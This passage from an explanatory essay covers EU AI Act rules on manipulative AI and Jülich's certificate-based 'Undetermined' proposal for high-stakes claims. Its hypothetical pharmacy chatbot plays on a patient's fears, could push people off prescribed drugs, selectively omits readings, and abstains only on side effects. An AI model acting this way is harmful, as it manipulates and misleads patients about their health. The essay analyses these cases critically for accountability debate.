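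The article's wording, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, seems inconsistent about whether intention matters. It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" used "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added "effect" to the original proposal, which had covered only systems intended to change behaviour. So a company can't defend itself just by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's choices. But "purposefully" still seems to require some intention, since somebody presumably has to have the purpose.

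The European Commission addressed this in guidelines published in February 2025. The law firms DLA Piper (2025) and Stevens & Bolton both read the guidelines as saying that it is enough for the system to deploy the techniques, even if no person intends to deceive anyone. This makes sense if we understand "purposefully" as Klenk understands "aims", so that a technique can have a purpose that no person chose.

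The guidelines require more than an effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. "Your children need you, so order today" probably isn't illegal under this article if the patient only buys his prescribed pills a day early. It might be illegal if the chatbot frightened people into replacing their prescribed drugs with the shop's herbal capsules, and some of them were likely to have strokes as a result.

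The prohibition in Article 5 doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. It also doesn't apply to misleading information that a generative system hallucinates, provided the company has told people that this can happen. In *Moffatt*, by contrast, a link to the correct rule in the chatbot's reply didn't help the airline. The two results are compatible because Article 5 bans a practice altogether, while Moffatt only wanted money back. The pharmacy's notice that its chatbot can make mistakes might keep the chatbot legal under Article 5, but the pharmacy might still owe a customer compensation for a particular mistake.

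The guidelines also divide the work of prevention. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards, exclude prohibited uses in their contracts and give deployers appropriate information, as far as is feasible and proportionate. This makes sense in the pharmacy's case because the pharmacy can't see how its supplier trained the model, and the supplier may never see the pharmacy's instructions. Without such arrangements, each could blame the other for the sentence about the children.

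On the Commission's reading, a company can break the rule even if no human intended the manipulation. But the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court could still decide that "purposefully" requires human intent.

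### No certificate, no verdict

Negligence law and Article 5 mostly settle who must answer once something has gone wrong. In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) instead proposes a rule about what a system may put forward. He takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when somebody has a construction that proves it. For example, most mathematicians would say that the digit 7 either appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π or doesn't, even if nobody knows which. Brouwer thought we aren't entitled to say even that until we have a method for settling the question.

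Jülich borrows only one rule from this theory of truth, which is to claim nothing without grounds one can show. He doesn't extend the theory itself to medicine or politics. Under his "Brouwerian assertibility constraint", a system may assert or deny a claim in a high-stakes matter, such as health or an election, only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give a reason, such as insufficient public evidence, a question outside its declared scope, or running out of computing time.

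A certificate contains the claim, a checkable ground for it (Jülich calls this a "witness"), the assumptions, the scope, the relevant dates and the origin of the sources. Independent auditors must control the check of the certificate or share control with the company, and people must be able to demand a new check.

In Jülich's fictional example, citizens ask an AI assistant whether a minister took bribes for oil leases. The assistant scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the public record supports the accusation. It can't determine the exact score, but it can certify a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u*. An institution outside the system has set a threshold τ, here 0.7. The assistant may return "Asserted" if ℓ ≥ τ and "Denied" if *u* < τ. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined".

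| Public record | Certified bounds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and leaked documents | 0.42 to 0.81 | Undetermined |
| An official inquiry finds that he took payments | 0.76 to 0.84 | Asserted |
| An inquiry and the courts clear him instead | 0.12 to 0.29 | Denied |

At the first stage, an ordinary system might compute a single score of 0.73 and tell people that the minister is probably corrupt. Jülich's assistant has to withhold judgement, because the score could lie on either side of 0.7.

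He also proves a simple result about systems that always answer yes or no. If such a system could attach a sound certificate to every answer, anyone could settle any question within its scope by running it and checking the certificate. For most realistic subjects, nobody has such a procedure, so a system that never returns "Undetermined" will sometimes have to answer without a certificate.

The patient could misread the word "Denied". Suppose he asks whether it is risky to take ibuprofen with his new drug, and the certified bounds are 0.55 and 0.65. The rule returns "Denied" because both are below 0.7, even though both are above the middle of the scale. Jülich stresses that the status concerns whether the system is entitled to make the claim, not whether the claim is true, but a worried patient may read it as "there is no risk". A separate, much lower threshold for denial would make this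 mistake less likely.

Jülich accepts that his proposal is an ideal. For large models, the bounds current methods can certify are often too wide to be useful. A strict system would therefore decline to answer many questions, and frustrated users might go back to chatbots that answer everything. He suggests adding a smaller component to an ordinary language model to check its claims and block those that lack a certificate.

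### Can a certificate replace someone who answers?

For some purposes, a certificate would serve the patient better than a speaker. If he asks a pharmacist how she knows these drugs prevent strokes, she may say everybody knows it, but the certificate would direct him to the trials. The chatbot also couldn't tell him that the drug will cut his own risk by 37 per cent unless it could show where the figure came from. Sparrow and Flenady think that whoever vouches for a machine usually needs a way to check its outputs, so certificates could help a person vouch responsibly.

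But the certificate may guarantee less than he thinks. In the example of the minister, it shows that the assistant's score lies between two numbers. If the score is a poor measure of the evidence, the verdict can be wrong even when the bounds are correct. Jülich agrees that a certificate doesn't guarantee truth and can't correct biased training data. Somebody still has to defend the choice of score and threshold.

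The constraint also applies only to claims. The average of the patient's last three readings would pass, even if the chatbot had left out nine lower ones. "Your children need you" might pass too, and "order today" isn't a claim. So the rule could stop the chatbot from inventing a percentage, but not from selecting evidence or playing on his fears.

A certificate also can't compensate a man who has already taken the wrong pills. If researchers later withdraw one of the trials, it can only record the change. The right to demand a new check is worth little unless somebody has to consider the demand. Jülich himself writes that "acknowledgment and answerability remain human tasks". He also warns that a company could manipulate how often its system abstains, for example by narrowing its scope, and that abstention could then become "responsibility-laundering". The pharmacy might have its chatbot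 assert the benefits of its pills, with a certificate each time, but return "Undetermined" whenever someone asked about side effects. The pharmacy would be following the rule, but a man who takes ibuprofen would still need a pharmacist to tell him whether the pills are safe for him.
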